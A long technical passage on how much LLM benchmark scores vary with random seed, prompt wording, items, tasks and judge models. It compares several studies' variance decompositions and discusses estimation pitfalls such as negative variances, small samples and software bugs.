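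Duan's study measures the effect of a less obvious overlap in its own comparisons. The gain on a problem is the success rate after training minus the base model's success rate, and every training run's gain uses the same estimate of the base rate. If the base model was unlucky on a problem, all the runs seem to have improved on it. Using separate baseline estimates for the two sides of each comparison lowered the ceilings for independent training runs from 0.89 and 0.90 to 0.80 and 0.84. The correlations between one existing trained model's gains and a new run's gains fell from 0.52 and 0.34 for the two base models to 0.37 and 0.28.

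A shared error can also push the forecast and the measured gain in opposite directions. If the same attempts supply both the base success rate used as the forecast and the baseline subtracted to compute the gain, a lucky streak raises the forecast and lowers the apparent gain, making the forecast look worse than it is. Using separate attempts for the forecast and the baseline removes the bias in either direction.

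## How much do scores vary with seed, prompt wording, item and task?

The worked example used invented variance components, but researchers have estimated real ones for all four facets. Their percentages are hard to compare because a "share of the variance" can be a share of the variance of single answers, of one benchmark average, or of a set of averages. The table below uses the invented components to show how much this choice matters. The first column of figures gives each component's share of the variance of a single answer. The second gives its share of the error in one task's score, measured with 100 items, one wording and one run.

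| Source | Share of single-answer variance | Share of error in the task's score |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 14% | none, since the task is fixed |
| Item within task | 41% | 10% |
| Wording, including task × wording | 3% | 79% |
| Item × wording | 7% | 2% |
| Seed | 36% | 9% |

Wording could explain 3% of the variance or 79% of it, depending on how the scores are averaged. Averaging over 100 items shrinks the item and seed terms but not the wording's effect on the task as a whole. To compare two studies, a reader needs to know how many items, wordings, runs and models each one averaged over. Multiplying a component's share by the number of conditions it was averaged over recovers its relative size for a single answer.

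### Seed

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses millions of graded answers to compare more than 100,000 pairs of models. Wang calls the variance between items' success rates "data noise" and the variance between repeated answers to the same item "prediction noise". For one model, these are the item and seed components, and they add up to the variance of a single score.

Most of Wang's results concern pairs of models. For each question, Wang subtracts one model's score from the other's, then splits the variance of these differences into data noise and prediction noise. Difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out, so the remaining data noise comes from questions that suit one model better than the other (the model-item interaction). Random variation in the two models' runs doesn't cancel, so the pair's prediction noise is the sum of the two models' prediction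 noises.

Prediction noise is usually larger than data noise at temperatures from 0.7 to 1 (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words). On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang had about 1,000 answers per problem from each model. Data noise typically had less than half the standard error of prediction noise, and so less than a quarter of the variance. For two models that had started training from the same saved state, data noise on a benchmark of 500 software repairs had only about a sixth of the standard error of prediction noise, or about 1/36 of the variance.

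Lowering the temperature can reverse which source of noise is larger. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominates at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stays about the same. This is expected for a single model, because the total variance is p(1 − p), where p is the overall accuracy. If a lower temperature pushes each item's success rate towards 0 or 1 without changing p, it moves variance from the seed to the items and leaves the total unchanged.

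In Wang's simple model of the split, success rates across items roughly follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which is U-shaped, with many items near 0 or 1. If u is an item's success rate, the average of u(1 − u) over this distribution is p(1 − p)/2. The seed therefore accounts for half of the single-answer variance and the items for the other half. If two models match in success rate on every item, the difference between them has no data noise, and its prediction noise is p(1 − p), twice that of a single model.

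The total noise Wang measured is close to this value on many benchmarks. As a rule of thumb, then, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. That is about 4 points for models that solve half of HumanEval's 164 coding problems. However, on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, differences between models that score near chance are noisier than the Beta model predicts, because the models' lucky guesses are largely unrelated. Wang's evidence is also limited to answers marked right or wrong.

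Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found a smaller role for the seed. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice, with two prompt templates and five runs each. The site's own tests marked all 15,840 programs. For N problems and R runs per problem, the variance of a model's average score is

(item variance + seed variance / R) / N

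Additional runs shrink only the seed term. Even an unlimited number of runs can only bring the variance down from (item variance + seed variance)/N to (item variance)/N. Zhou and colleagues call the ratio of these two quantities the variance ceiling:

variance ceiling = 1 + seed variance / item variance

The name refers to a ceiling on how much repeated runs can reduce the variance. A value of 2 means that unlimited runs would halve the variance, and a value of 1 means that they would not reduce it at all. The median was 1.34 over the 14 models with consistent settings, with a range of 1.05 to 1.71. For the median model, unlimited runs would reduce the standard error by only 14%.

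The seed accounted for a median of about 26% of the variance in single answers, ranging from about 5% to 41% between models. When each problem's score was averaged over five runs, the seed's median share fell to 6.4%. The seed mattered little because, on average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Zhou and colleagues point out that their temperature of 0.3 is lower than many evaluations use, and that the seed could matter more on a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty.

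Wang concludes that averaging over runs can make an evaluation much more precise, while Zhou and colleagues conclude that it adds little precision. The conclusions differ partly because of temperature and partly because they concern different quantities. Suppose two models both have 75 parts item variance and 25 parts seed variance, close to the median for the coding problems, and their success rates across problems correlate at r. The difference between their scores then has prediction noise (from seeds) of 2 × 25 = 50 and data noise (from items) of 2 × 75 × (1 − r). Prediction noise is larger whenever r exceeds 2/3. Repeated runs can therefore remove most of the noise from a comparison of two similar models, even if they do little for an estimate of one model's score on new problems.

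The seed's share of single-answer variance equals the Brier floor divided by the Brier score of a constant forecast. In the coding data, a forecaster who knew every problem's success rate could score about three-quarters lower than the constant forecast. Under Wang's half-and-half split, the same knowledge would only halve the score. The noise ceiling for correlations with a single run is 0.86 in the coding data and 0.71 under Wang's split.

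Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which accuracy still varied because of the hardware and software running the models, with standard deviations of up to nine percentage points.

### Prompt wording

Sclar and colleagues (2024, cited in Messing) found that changing only the prompt's formatting could shift a model's accuracy by as much as 76 points. The gap between the best and worst formats is a poor guide to how much scores differ across typical wordings, and newer studies estimate variance instead. Their results seem to conflict. Messing attributes 2.7% of the variance of an average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, to prompt wording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues,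 2026) attributes about half of the variance to changes in the prompt for most of the open-weight models tested, which anyone can download, and more than a quarter for commercial models.

Messing's average covers 200 questions, four wordings, three models, three temperatures and eight repeats, or 57,600 answers. The variance of this average splits as follows:

| Source | Share of the variance of the MMLU average |
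|---|---|
| Items within subject categories | 72.2% |
| Item × model | 10.5% |
| Differences between categories | 7.7% |
| Choice of models | 6.7% |
| All prompt terms together | 2.7% |

Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings (Messing excluded a fifth, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter). This 1.4-point range suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 points. The corresponding variance, about 0.00005, is tiny compared with the variance of a single answer at this accuracy, which is about 0.13.

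Romanou and colleagues made altered copies of six multiple-choice benchmarks and two others, with changes such as typos, extra spaces, added quotation marks, personas and paraphrases. For each model and benchmark, they recorded whether the model answered each question correctly under each change, rather than averaging over questions. They split the variance in these results into an item part, which is the variance between the questions' average scores, and a prompt part, which is the average variance within a question. A question adds the most to the prompt part when the model answers it correctly under half of the changes.

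The difference in denominators explains only part of the gap. Messing's design averages over 200 questions in four wordings each, which divides the item component by 200 and the interaction of item and wording by 800. An interaction as large as the within-category item component would still make up about 18% of the variance of the average. All the prompt terms together make up only 2.7%, so for a single answer the interaction can be at most about 15% as large as the item component. In the Brittlebench data for open-weight models, the prompt part is about as large as the item part.

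Some of the variance that Romanou and colleagues attribute to prompts may come from the seed. They ran each question once under each change, so they could not tell whether an answer flipped because of the new wording or because of a new random draw. They therefore describe their prompt share as an upper bound. In the worked example, leaving aside differences between tasks, the same method would assign 53% of the variance to prompts, although wording accounts for only 11% and the seed for the rest. The overstatement in the real data could be much smaller. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, ran at temperature zero, where answers vary less.

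Messing's figures could just as easily hide a large seed component. The shares in the table leave about 0.2% for the seed and all other errors, but the seed component is averaged over 57,600 answers and the item component over only 200. If the whole 0.2% came from the seed, then for a single answer the seed component would be about 80% as large as the within-category item component. Rounding makes this figure very rough, but finding little seed noise in an average doesn't show that single answers are stable.

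The two studies also allow different kinds of change. Messing allows only variants that keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format and the amount of reasoning the same. Romanou and colleagues allow anything that leaves the correct answer unchanged and removes no information needed to find it. Human annotators and a model checked samples of the altered questions, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. But a question that keeps its information can still become harder to read. The following table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from the original benchmark to the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

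| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Added characters around the prompt | Added context, such as personas | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases, which come closest to what Messing varied, did little harm to any of these models except GPT-5. Damaged text did much more harm. The low figures for paraphrases may slightly understate the harm, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions clearer.

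The two estimates are therefore compatible. A clean rewording usually moves an average score by about a point. Typos and stray characters can lower it by much more and change which questions a model gets right. We can't tell how much of the Brittlebench half comes from wording and how much from the seed until someone repeats each condition. The relevant figure for a forecast depends on the prompts it is meant to cover. A company that writes its own prompts faces something like Messing's universe, while a forecast for a public chatbot has to account for users' typos.

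Changes in wording can also affect how models rank against each other. A single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of the cases that Romanou and colleagues examined. Adding quotation marks and newlines disrupted rankings the most. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the rank correlations between the original and altered rankings were 0.63 to 0.67 for these changes. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave correlations of 0.87 to 0.91. Some models already had similar scores, so a very small change in score can be enough to swap neighbors in the ranking.

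*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 responses from each of 12 models to each of ten prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle. The researchers counted the ideas and used an automated scorer to rate their originality.

| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
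| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model × prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

These shares include differences between models, which the Brittlebench shares leave out. Without the model's main effect, prompts and their interaction with the model account for 82% of the variance in originality and 31% in the number of ideas. The seed accounts for the remaining 18% and 69%. The 18% understates how much single ideas vary, because each originality score is the mean over the ideas in one response, about 48 on average.

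The large prompt effect on originality comes mostly from prompts that change the request rather than reword it. Five of the ten prompts add a strategy, such as telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet or that it should avoid generic ideas. Four others make minor changes to the phrasing, format, order or spelling, and they scored about the same as the plain instruction. The strategies also suited some models better than others. Grok 4.1 ranked first with the creative persona but as low as eleventh with other prompts. Every prompt was about the same bottle, so the study can't estimate how much scores vary between items.

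Two other studies show how the effect of the prompt facet grows when it includes more than phrasing. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, switching the same questions from multiple choice to open-ended answers raised measured resistance to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by 19.6 points and lowered accuracy on MMLU by 9.2 points. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so the gaps combine the effects of format and scoring. *Knowledge without Wisdom* attributes 15% of the variance to the choice of model and prompting strategy, but it decomposes the squared gap between models' ratings of lessons and pupils' learning gains. The 15% is therefore a share of variation in error and is not comparable with shares of variation in scores.

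Messing counts an agent's harness, the software that supplies its system prompt, its tools and the loop in which it works, as part of the prompt. Messing estimates that the interaction of model and harness has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, based on 22,198 attempts by 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Adding tasks would not reduce this part of the error.

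### Items

Differences between questions within a category account for 72.2% of the variance of Messing's MMLU average, and differences between categories account for another 7.7%. One reason these shares are so large is that the design has only 200 questions, while the 288 answers to each question average out variation from the seed. Messing treats the questions as a sample from a larger pool, so the difficulty of the particular 200 counts as error.

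Most of this error disappears if the forecast is about one particular model on those 200 questions. Fixing the questions removes the item and category terms and the item-model interaction, which together make up 90.4% of the variance. Fixing the model removes another 6.7%. Nearly all of the remaining variance, about 2.9% of the original, comes from the prompt terms. Prompt wording is therefore the main source of error in a forecast about this fixed test, although it is negligible in a forecast about MMLU questions in general. The effect is still small in absolute terms, since scores under the four wordings differed by at most 1.4 points.

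Items account for a smaller but still large share of the variance in single answers. To make the estimates for right-or-wrong answers comparable, the next table shows them all relative to the variance of one model's single answers within a benchmark.

| Source of the estimate | Items | Wording | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 99 coding problems, median model | 74% | held fixed | 26% |
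| Wang's Beta model | 50% | held fixed | 50% |
| Romanou and colleagues, most open-weight models | about 50% | about 50% together with the seed | included under wording |
| Romanou and colleagues, commercial models | up to about 75% | over 25% together with the seed | included under wording |

All of these figures except Wang's, which follows from a theoretical distribution, were measured on particular benchmarks and vary between them. In the Brittlebench data, the prompt accounts for more than half of the variance on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The item accounts for more than the prompt does on ARC, TruthfulQA, LogiQA and MathQA. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached similar competence on MMLU and GPQA, so they differ mainly in robustness to the prompt.

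Some of the item variance is common to all models, which helps an evaluator who has other models' results. Messing's design averages this common component over 200 questions and the interaction of item and model over 600 question-model combinations. Before averaging, the common component is about 2.3 times as large as the interaction. This implies a correlation of about 0.7 between two models' true success rates across questions in the same category, though the figure is rough because it rests on three models. If it held for other models too, an evaluator could forecast fairly well which MMLU questions a new model will get right from another model's success rates alone.

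The same correlation affects how much the seed matters. It is 0.7, just above the 2/3 at which prediction noise exceeds data noise when comparing two models that have the coding problems' median split between the two kinds of noise. Wang's plots of individual questions also show that models with similar overall accuracy tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.

### Tasks

Moving between benchmarks can change scores far more than moving between subjects within one. In the main data of *Safety Under Scaffolding*, six models answered questions from four safety benchmarks, either directly or through one of three scaffolds. The 60,112 scored responses give these shares of single-response variance:

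| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5% |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Remainder, including items and seed | 77.6% |

The 15.1% of variance attributed to the benchmark partly reflects differences in the benchmarks' definitions of a safe response. When the models answered directly, only 33.8% of responses on the sycophancy benchmark counted as safe, a much lower share than on the other three. A forecaster who knows which benchmark will be used can predict much of this difference.

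The interaction of model and benchmark affects rankings, and its share of the variance depends heavily on the denominator. It accounts for 1.9% of the variance of single responses, but 58.8% of the random variance in the G study, which starts from 80 averages, one for each combination of five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks. Averaging over hundreds of responses removes almost all the variation from items and seeds. The random variance evidently also excludes differences in average score between benchmarks, since those are many times larger than the interaction.

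Both figures are correct, but they apply to different questions. The 1.9% is relevant to forecasts of individual responses, where knowing that a model does unusually well on one benchmark adds little to knowing the benchmark. For claims that one model is safer than another, the relevant figure is 58.8%. The estimated variance between the models' universe scores is 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 points. With the coefficient of 0.251, this implies a relative standard error of about 4.5 points for a model's overall average. The error from the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds is therefore larger than the typical difference between the models.

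With only four benchmarks, any one can strongly affect the coefficient. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises it from 0.251 to 0.58. On that benchmark, a scaffold that splits each question into parts lowered the measured safety of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8, so the apparent order of the models depends on the scaffold as well as the benchmark.

Differences between MMLU's subject categories are a much weaker version of the same facet. They account for 7.7% of the variance of Messing's average, about a tenth as much as the questions within categories. Subjects in one benchmark have the same format and scoring rule, whereas separate safety benchmarks may share neither. Predicting a model's results on some MMLU subjects from its results on others is easier than predicting its bias scores from its sycophancy results.

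### When a model grades the answers

Many evaluations have no answer key and use a language model, known as a judge, to decide whether an answer is good or safe. This adds another facet. Messing studied it with 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Four models responded to them, which left 141 responses after the removal of three refusals. Three judges then rated each response as safe or unsafe under different wordings of the grading instructions. The variance of the average safety rate had these main sources:

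| Source | Share of the variance of the average |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Items within hazard categories | 20.8% |
| Item × judge | 16.7% |
| Wording × judge | 12.4% |
| Wording | under 0.5% |

The three terms that involve the judge add up to 73%, and to between 68% and 83% when any one judge is left out, so the result doesn't depend on a single unusual judge. The responses were mostly uncontroversial, with 94% rated safe, and disagreement was concentrated in the few borderline cases. The wording's main effect would be misleading on its own, because the wordings gave nearly the same safety rate on average, but a wording that made one judge stricter could make another more lenient.

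The variance terms rank differently for a single verdict than for the average, because the average covers three judges but 423 combinations of item and judge. For a single verdict, the interaction of item and judge is more than 50 times as large as the judge's main effect. Someone forecasting the overall safety rate mostly needs to know how strict the judge is, but for individual verdicts it helps more to know which responses that judge would treat differently from other judges.

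When the aim is to rank systems, the important error is the interaction of system and judge: a judge may consistently favor some systems more than other judges do. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, proves that adding items cannot remove this error. Write s for systems, i for items and j for judges, and n for the number of each, with r for repeated judgments. The relative error variance of a system's average grade is

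σ²(si)/n(i) + σ²(sj)/n(j) + σ²(sij)/[n(i)n(j)] + σ²(e)/[n(i)n(j)n(r)]

With one judge, n(j) is 1. As the number of items grows without limit, the first, third and fourth terms shrink to zero, but the second stays at σ²(sj) because it contains no n(i). The generalizability coefficient therefore approaches

σ²(s) / [σ²(s) + σ²(sj)]

and can never exceed it. Anand acknowledges that this follows from the standard algebra of D studies. The new part is the measurement of the ceiling, from about 350,000 grades on a scale from 0 to 5. The systems were 14 models, each in three prompt configurations. The items came from three public sets of open-ended requests and from a fourth set that Anand selected because systems differed on them.

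| Item set | Single-judge ceiling, all nine judges | Single-judge ceiling, six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |
| Anand's selected items | 0.746 | 0.929 |

The nine judges include an outdated model, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate that Anand added to study the facet, so the right-hand column is closer to what an evaluator would get today. Both columns are correct for the population of judges they represent. The noise ceiling, which is the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could expect with one judge's average grades on MT-Bench, is 0.89 for a current judge and 0.77 for a judge from the wider panel, even with unlimited items.

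Judges' preference for their own answers explains only 0.8% to 4.8% of the interaction. The problem also affects human judges. On an older summarization dataset with 16 systems, Anand found that the ratio of the interaction to the variance between systems was 0.07 to 0.13 for model judges, 0.34 for human experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. The form of the question matters more. When the judges picked the better of two answers instead of giving grades, the ceiling rose to 0.986.

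These ceilings also depend on whether "system" means a model or a model with a particular prompt configuration. On MT-Bench, differences between prompt configurations of the same model make up 55.7% of the variance between systems. If the goal is to rank models regardless of configuration, that variance no longer counts as signal, and the nine-judge ceiling falls from 0.600 to 0.404. A perfect forecaster's correlation could then be at most 0.64.

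## How far can the variance estimates be trusted?

Every variance component in the previous section is an estimate, and its error carries over to any Brier floor, noise ceiling or standard error calculated from it. Even a large dataset can give a poor estimate. For example, a study that collects ten thousand answers using only four wordings may estimate the wording component poorly, because the accuracy of that estimate depends on how many wordings were sampled.

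### Too few wordings or models

Suppose a study measures k wordings so precisely that the only uncertainty comes from which wordings it included. If wording effects follow a normal distribution, then k − 1 times the ratio of the estimated variance to the true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. This gives a 95% interval for the true variance as a multiple of the estimate.

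| Conditions sampled | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 × estimate | 39.5 × estimate |
| 4 | 0.32 × estimate | 13.9 × estimate |
| 5 | 0.36 × estimate | 8.3 × estimate |
| 10 | 0.47 × estimate | 3.3 × estimate |
| 42 | 0.68 × estimate | 1.6 × estimate |

Real studies do slightly worse, because they also have noise within each condition. In Kishore's simulated ratings, the prompt component, estimated from four prompts, was 0.053, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996. The model component, estimated from three models, was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The upper limit for models is more than twice the total variance of the ratings. The run-to-run component, estimated from thousands of repeats, had a much narrower interval, from 0.104 to 0.112.

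The same arithmetic applies to the four wordings in Messing's MMLU study. Their scores have a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 points, which is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.4 to 2.6 points, so we can't conclude that a fifth clean wording would also score within a point or so of the others.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* used a bootstrap to calculate the interval of 0 to 0.879 around its coefficient of 0.251. It drew five models at random from the original five, with replacement, and recalculated the coefficient, repeating this 10,000 times. Only about 4% of draws contain all five models, and the rest repeat some models and omit others. The coefficient exceeded 0.70 in 18.4% of the draws.

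Even this interval is incomplete, because the draws resampled the models but not the four benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses of the same experiment gave coefficients of 0.00 (using the data before exclusions), 0.37 (including a sixth model) and 0.58 (omitting the sycophancy benchmark). All three intervals include zero.

Error variances are often easier to estimate than coefficients. Even with 42 systems, Anand's interval for the variance between systems was wider than the estimate itself. The interval for the smallest difference between two systems that the benchmark could reliably detect was only about ±7%, because that difference depends only on the error variance. When there are few objects to rank, the standard error of a score is therefore more trustworthy than the noise ceiling, which also depends on the variance between objects.

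The ranking of possible design improvements can be more dependable than the estimates it is based on. In 1,000 simulated datasets that met the model's assumptions, Messing's method picked the most effective change every time.

More wordings are easy to add, and Kishore recommends six to ten checked paraphrases. Suitable models are harder to find. One option is to treat the models as fixed, which raises Eρ² from 0.93 to 0.98 in the simulated design with four prompts and three models, but the higher figure applies only to the judgments of those three models.

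### Negative variances

Estimates of variance can be negative, even though a true variance can't be. This can happen with analysis of variance (ANOVA), the classical method, because it estimates components by subtraction. For wordings, it takes the observed variance between the wordings' average scores and subtracts the amount that chance would produce if all wordings were equivalent.

In the worked example, the item-wording interaction and the seed together have a variance of 0.095 per answer. With 100 items, chance therefore contributes 0.00095 to the variance between wording averages. If the observed variance is 0.0006, the estimated variance due to wording is 0.0006 − 0.00095 = −0.00035. Negative estimates are common when the true component is close to zero.

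Analysts usually replace a negative variance estimate with zero, but always doing so makes the estimates of small components too large on average, because it raises the negative estimates without lowering the ones that are too high. Anand uses zero when reporting shares of the variance but keeps the negative number when adding up the total error, which would otherwise look too large.

Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) avoids negative estimates. It searches for the non-negative variance components that make the observed scores most probable, after allowing for the information used to estimate averages. With complete data, it agrees with ANOVA unless ANOVA gives a negative value. With incomplete data, it can use all the available scores, so the scaffolding study could include a sixth model that had no valid results on one benchmark. When Kishore deleted 3% of the simulated ratings at random,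 no REML component changed by more than 0.001.

A REML estimate of exactly zero needs the same caution as a negative ANOVA estimate. It may mean that the facet has no effect, or that the study sampled too few conditions to detect one. An interval helps tell these apart, but the usual "estimate plus or minus two standard errors" works badly near zero, where the uncertainty is lopsided. Anand instead used a parametric bootstrap, which simulates hundreds of new datasets from the estimated components and re-estimates the components in each. ANOVA was the practical choice for re-estimating them because it is much faster than REML.

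### Right-or-wrong answers

The linear model of the first section adds effects to a probability. This causes trouble near 0 and 1: if a wording costs 10 points, an item with a 5% success rate would end up at −5%. A logit model adds the effects to the log-odds instead:

log[P / (1 − P)] = overall level + item effect + wording effect + interactions

Any sum on the right-hand side then corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1. A wording that lowers the log-odds by 1 takes one item from 50% to 27% and another from 95% to 87%. The logit model describes both drops with a single main effect, but the linear model also requires an interaction between item and wording, because the two items lost different numbers of points. Some of the interaction in a linear decomposition may therefore come from the choice of scale.

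Messing fitted both models to the MMLU data. Items within categories accounted for 72.2% of the variance of the average in the linear model and 71.4% in the logit model, while the prompt terms accounted for 2.7% and 6.1%. Items matter most on both scales, but the size of the prompt share depends on the scale, so a difference between 3% and 6% in such a study deserves little weight.

The better scale depends on the purpose. The Brier score measures squared differences between probabilities, so variance components from the linear model can be used directly to calculate its floor, while those from the logit model must first be converted to the probability scale. The logit model is safer for predicting success rates near 0 or 1.

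Evaluators of agents often need other measures, such as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts (pass^k) or in at least one (pass@k). *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives exact sampling variances for the standard estimators of both, and separates variation between runs from differences between tasks.

### Two meanings of accuracy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a statistical model for benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3). The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. In generalizability theory, this is the choice between treating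 items as fixed or random.

Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have nearly the same estimate but very different standard errors. In the worked example, with 100 items from one task and a wording that the forecast specifies, the standard errors calculated earlier for one run are 2.8 points for benchmark accuracy and 4.3 points for generalized accuracy. After ten runs, they fall to 0.9 and 3.4 points. A forecast that differs from the ten-run estimate by 3 points is clearly wrong about the benchmark, but could easily be right about the wider pool of questions.

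The most common standard error formula divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, the formula is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

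Some leaderboards publish intervals based only on reruns of the same tasks, which readers may wrongly take as evidence about the models in general. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, such intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing also included variance from the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

Leaving out a facet makes the intervals less reliable as the sample grows. Messing tested this on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, using judge models in place of the voters. Nominal 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording worked reasonably well for samples of 100 matches. With 2,000 matches, they contained the average over all the judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because the extra matches narrowed the interval around the result for that one judge and wording.

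Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, which is a logit model that treats the questions as random draws from a population. They tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks, including the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging, but its intervals were narrower. The mixed model needs extra assumptions, for example about how question difficulty is distributed. If these are wrong, the narrower intervals may be wrong too, although the model provides some ways to check the assumptions.

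The mixed model also separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. The tested language models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table task varied more between questions and less between attempts than results on the argument task. A forecaster who learns which questions are hard can therefore improve their forecasts more on the table task.

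### Small samples and priors

Running an agent on one difficult problem can cost hundreds of dollars, so some evaluations have very few attempts. The UK government's AI Security Institute developed a Bayesian version of the mixed model for these cases. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe it in *HiBayES* as suitable even for fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. The posterior gives a range of plausible values for each variance component instead of a single estimate that might be zero or negative.

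HiBayES gets more out of small samples through partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for each task towards the average of the others. A simple version shows how it works. In the worked example, tasks have a variance of 0.030, and single answers within a task have a variance of 0.170 from items and seed. With ten questions per task, a task's own score gets the weight

0.030 / (0.030 + 0.170/10) = 0.64

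and the overall average gets the remaining 0.36. If the model solves 4 of 10 questions on a task and two-thirds of all questions, the pooled estimate for the task is 50%. The weight has the form of a generalizability coefficient, so less reliable scores move further. HiBayES does this on the log-odds scale and also allows for uncertainty in the variances.

Pooling helps to estimate success rates, but two or three tasks provide little information about the variance between them, so that estimate may depend mostly on the prior. In one example from Luettgau and colleagues, which has only two domains, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. These scores are about 1.8 apart in log-odds, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.3, but the prior for this standard deviation puts 95% of its probability below 0.2. The 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers easily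 outweigh the prior when estimating the two success rates, but two domains are too few to outweigh it when estimating the variance between them. It is therefore worth trying several priors and reporting how much the variance estimate changes.

Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting the model, and checking afterwards that separate runs of the fitting algorithm agree. They call two models equivalent when the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule is less safe, because the same thing can happen when one model has too little data.

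*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) presents software that uses similar models to stop collecting data once an interval is narrow enough. This saves money, but the interval still accounts only for the sources of variation that the evaluator included in the model.

### What counts as the same prompt

Researchers have to choose which wordings to include in the study, since no estimation method can settle this for them, and their choice can greatly affect the estimates. Messing excluded the fifth MMLU wording because it didn't ask for a letter. Many of the responses to it broke off early. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%. If the other components stayed the same, this one wording would have increased the variance from prompts more than eighty-fold.

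Excluding prompts that don't specify the format is appropriate for forecasting success on careful paraphrases, but not on the prompts people actually write, because some people will forget to specify it.

Researchers disagree about what should vary between wordings. Messing holds the answer format constant, whereas Kishore would vary the output format, along with the order of the scoring criteria and the role assigned to the model. Kishore also warns against using paraphrases so similar that they hide the sensitivity to wording. The suggested safeguard is to have two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before anyone collects data. The timing matters because an analyst who has seen the scores could find a reason to drop any wording that changes them.

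### Faults in the software

Anand asked each judge to grade each answer three times to measure run-to-run variation. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were identical to the last character because the gateway that passed requests to the models had stored the earlier replies and was returning copies. These copies made the estimated run-to-run variance zero. Anand noticed the problem only because the records included an identifier for each response.

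Caching like this assigns the seed variance to the wrong component. Each stored reply contains the luck of one draw, which then looks like a stable feature of that combination of conditions. In the worked example, the estimated item-wording interaction would be 0.095 instead of 0.015, and the estimated seed component would be zero. The estimated Brier floor for a known wording would drop from 0.080 to zero, so a perfect forecaster would seem to have room to improve. Additional runs would also seem pointless, although they would reduce the error.

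A different fault inflated the difference between two agent frameworks in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. The scoring code looked for a single capital letter as the answer, and in sentences such as "I can determine that..." it picked out the "I". One framework tended to give long answers and the other gave single letters, so the bug affected their scores unequally. Fixing it reduced the gap from 48 points to 15. Reading the raw responses revealed the bug, which hadn't shown up when the study compared many combinations of statistical choices.

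### Noise that isn't the same everywhere

A variance component is an average, and the noise may be much larger for some items than for others. Such differences are unavoidable when answers are scored right or wrong, because the seed variance depends on the success rate. After 20 attempts, the standard error of the measured success rate is 11 points for an item that the model solves half the time and 5 points for one that it solves 95% of the time. The average error would therefore be too strict a standard for a forecast on the first item and too lenient for one on the second.

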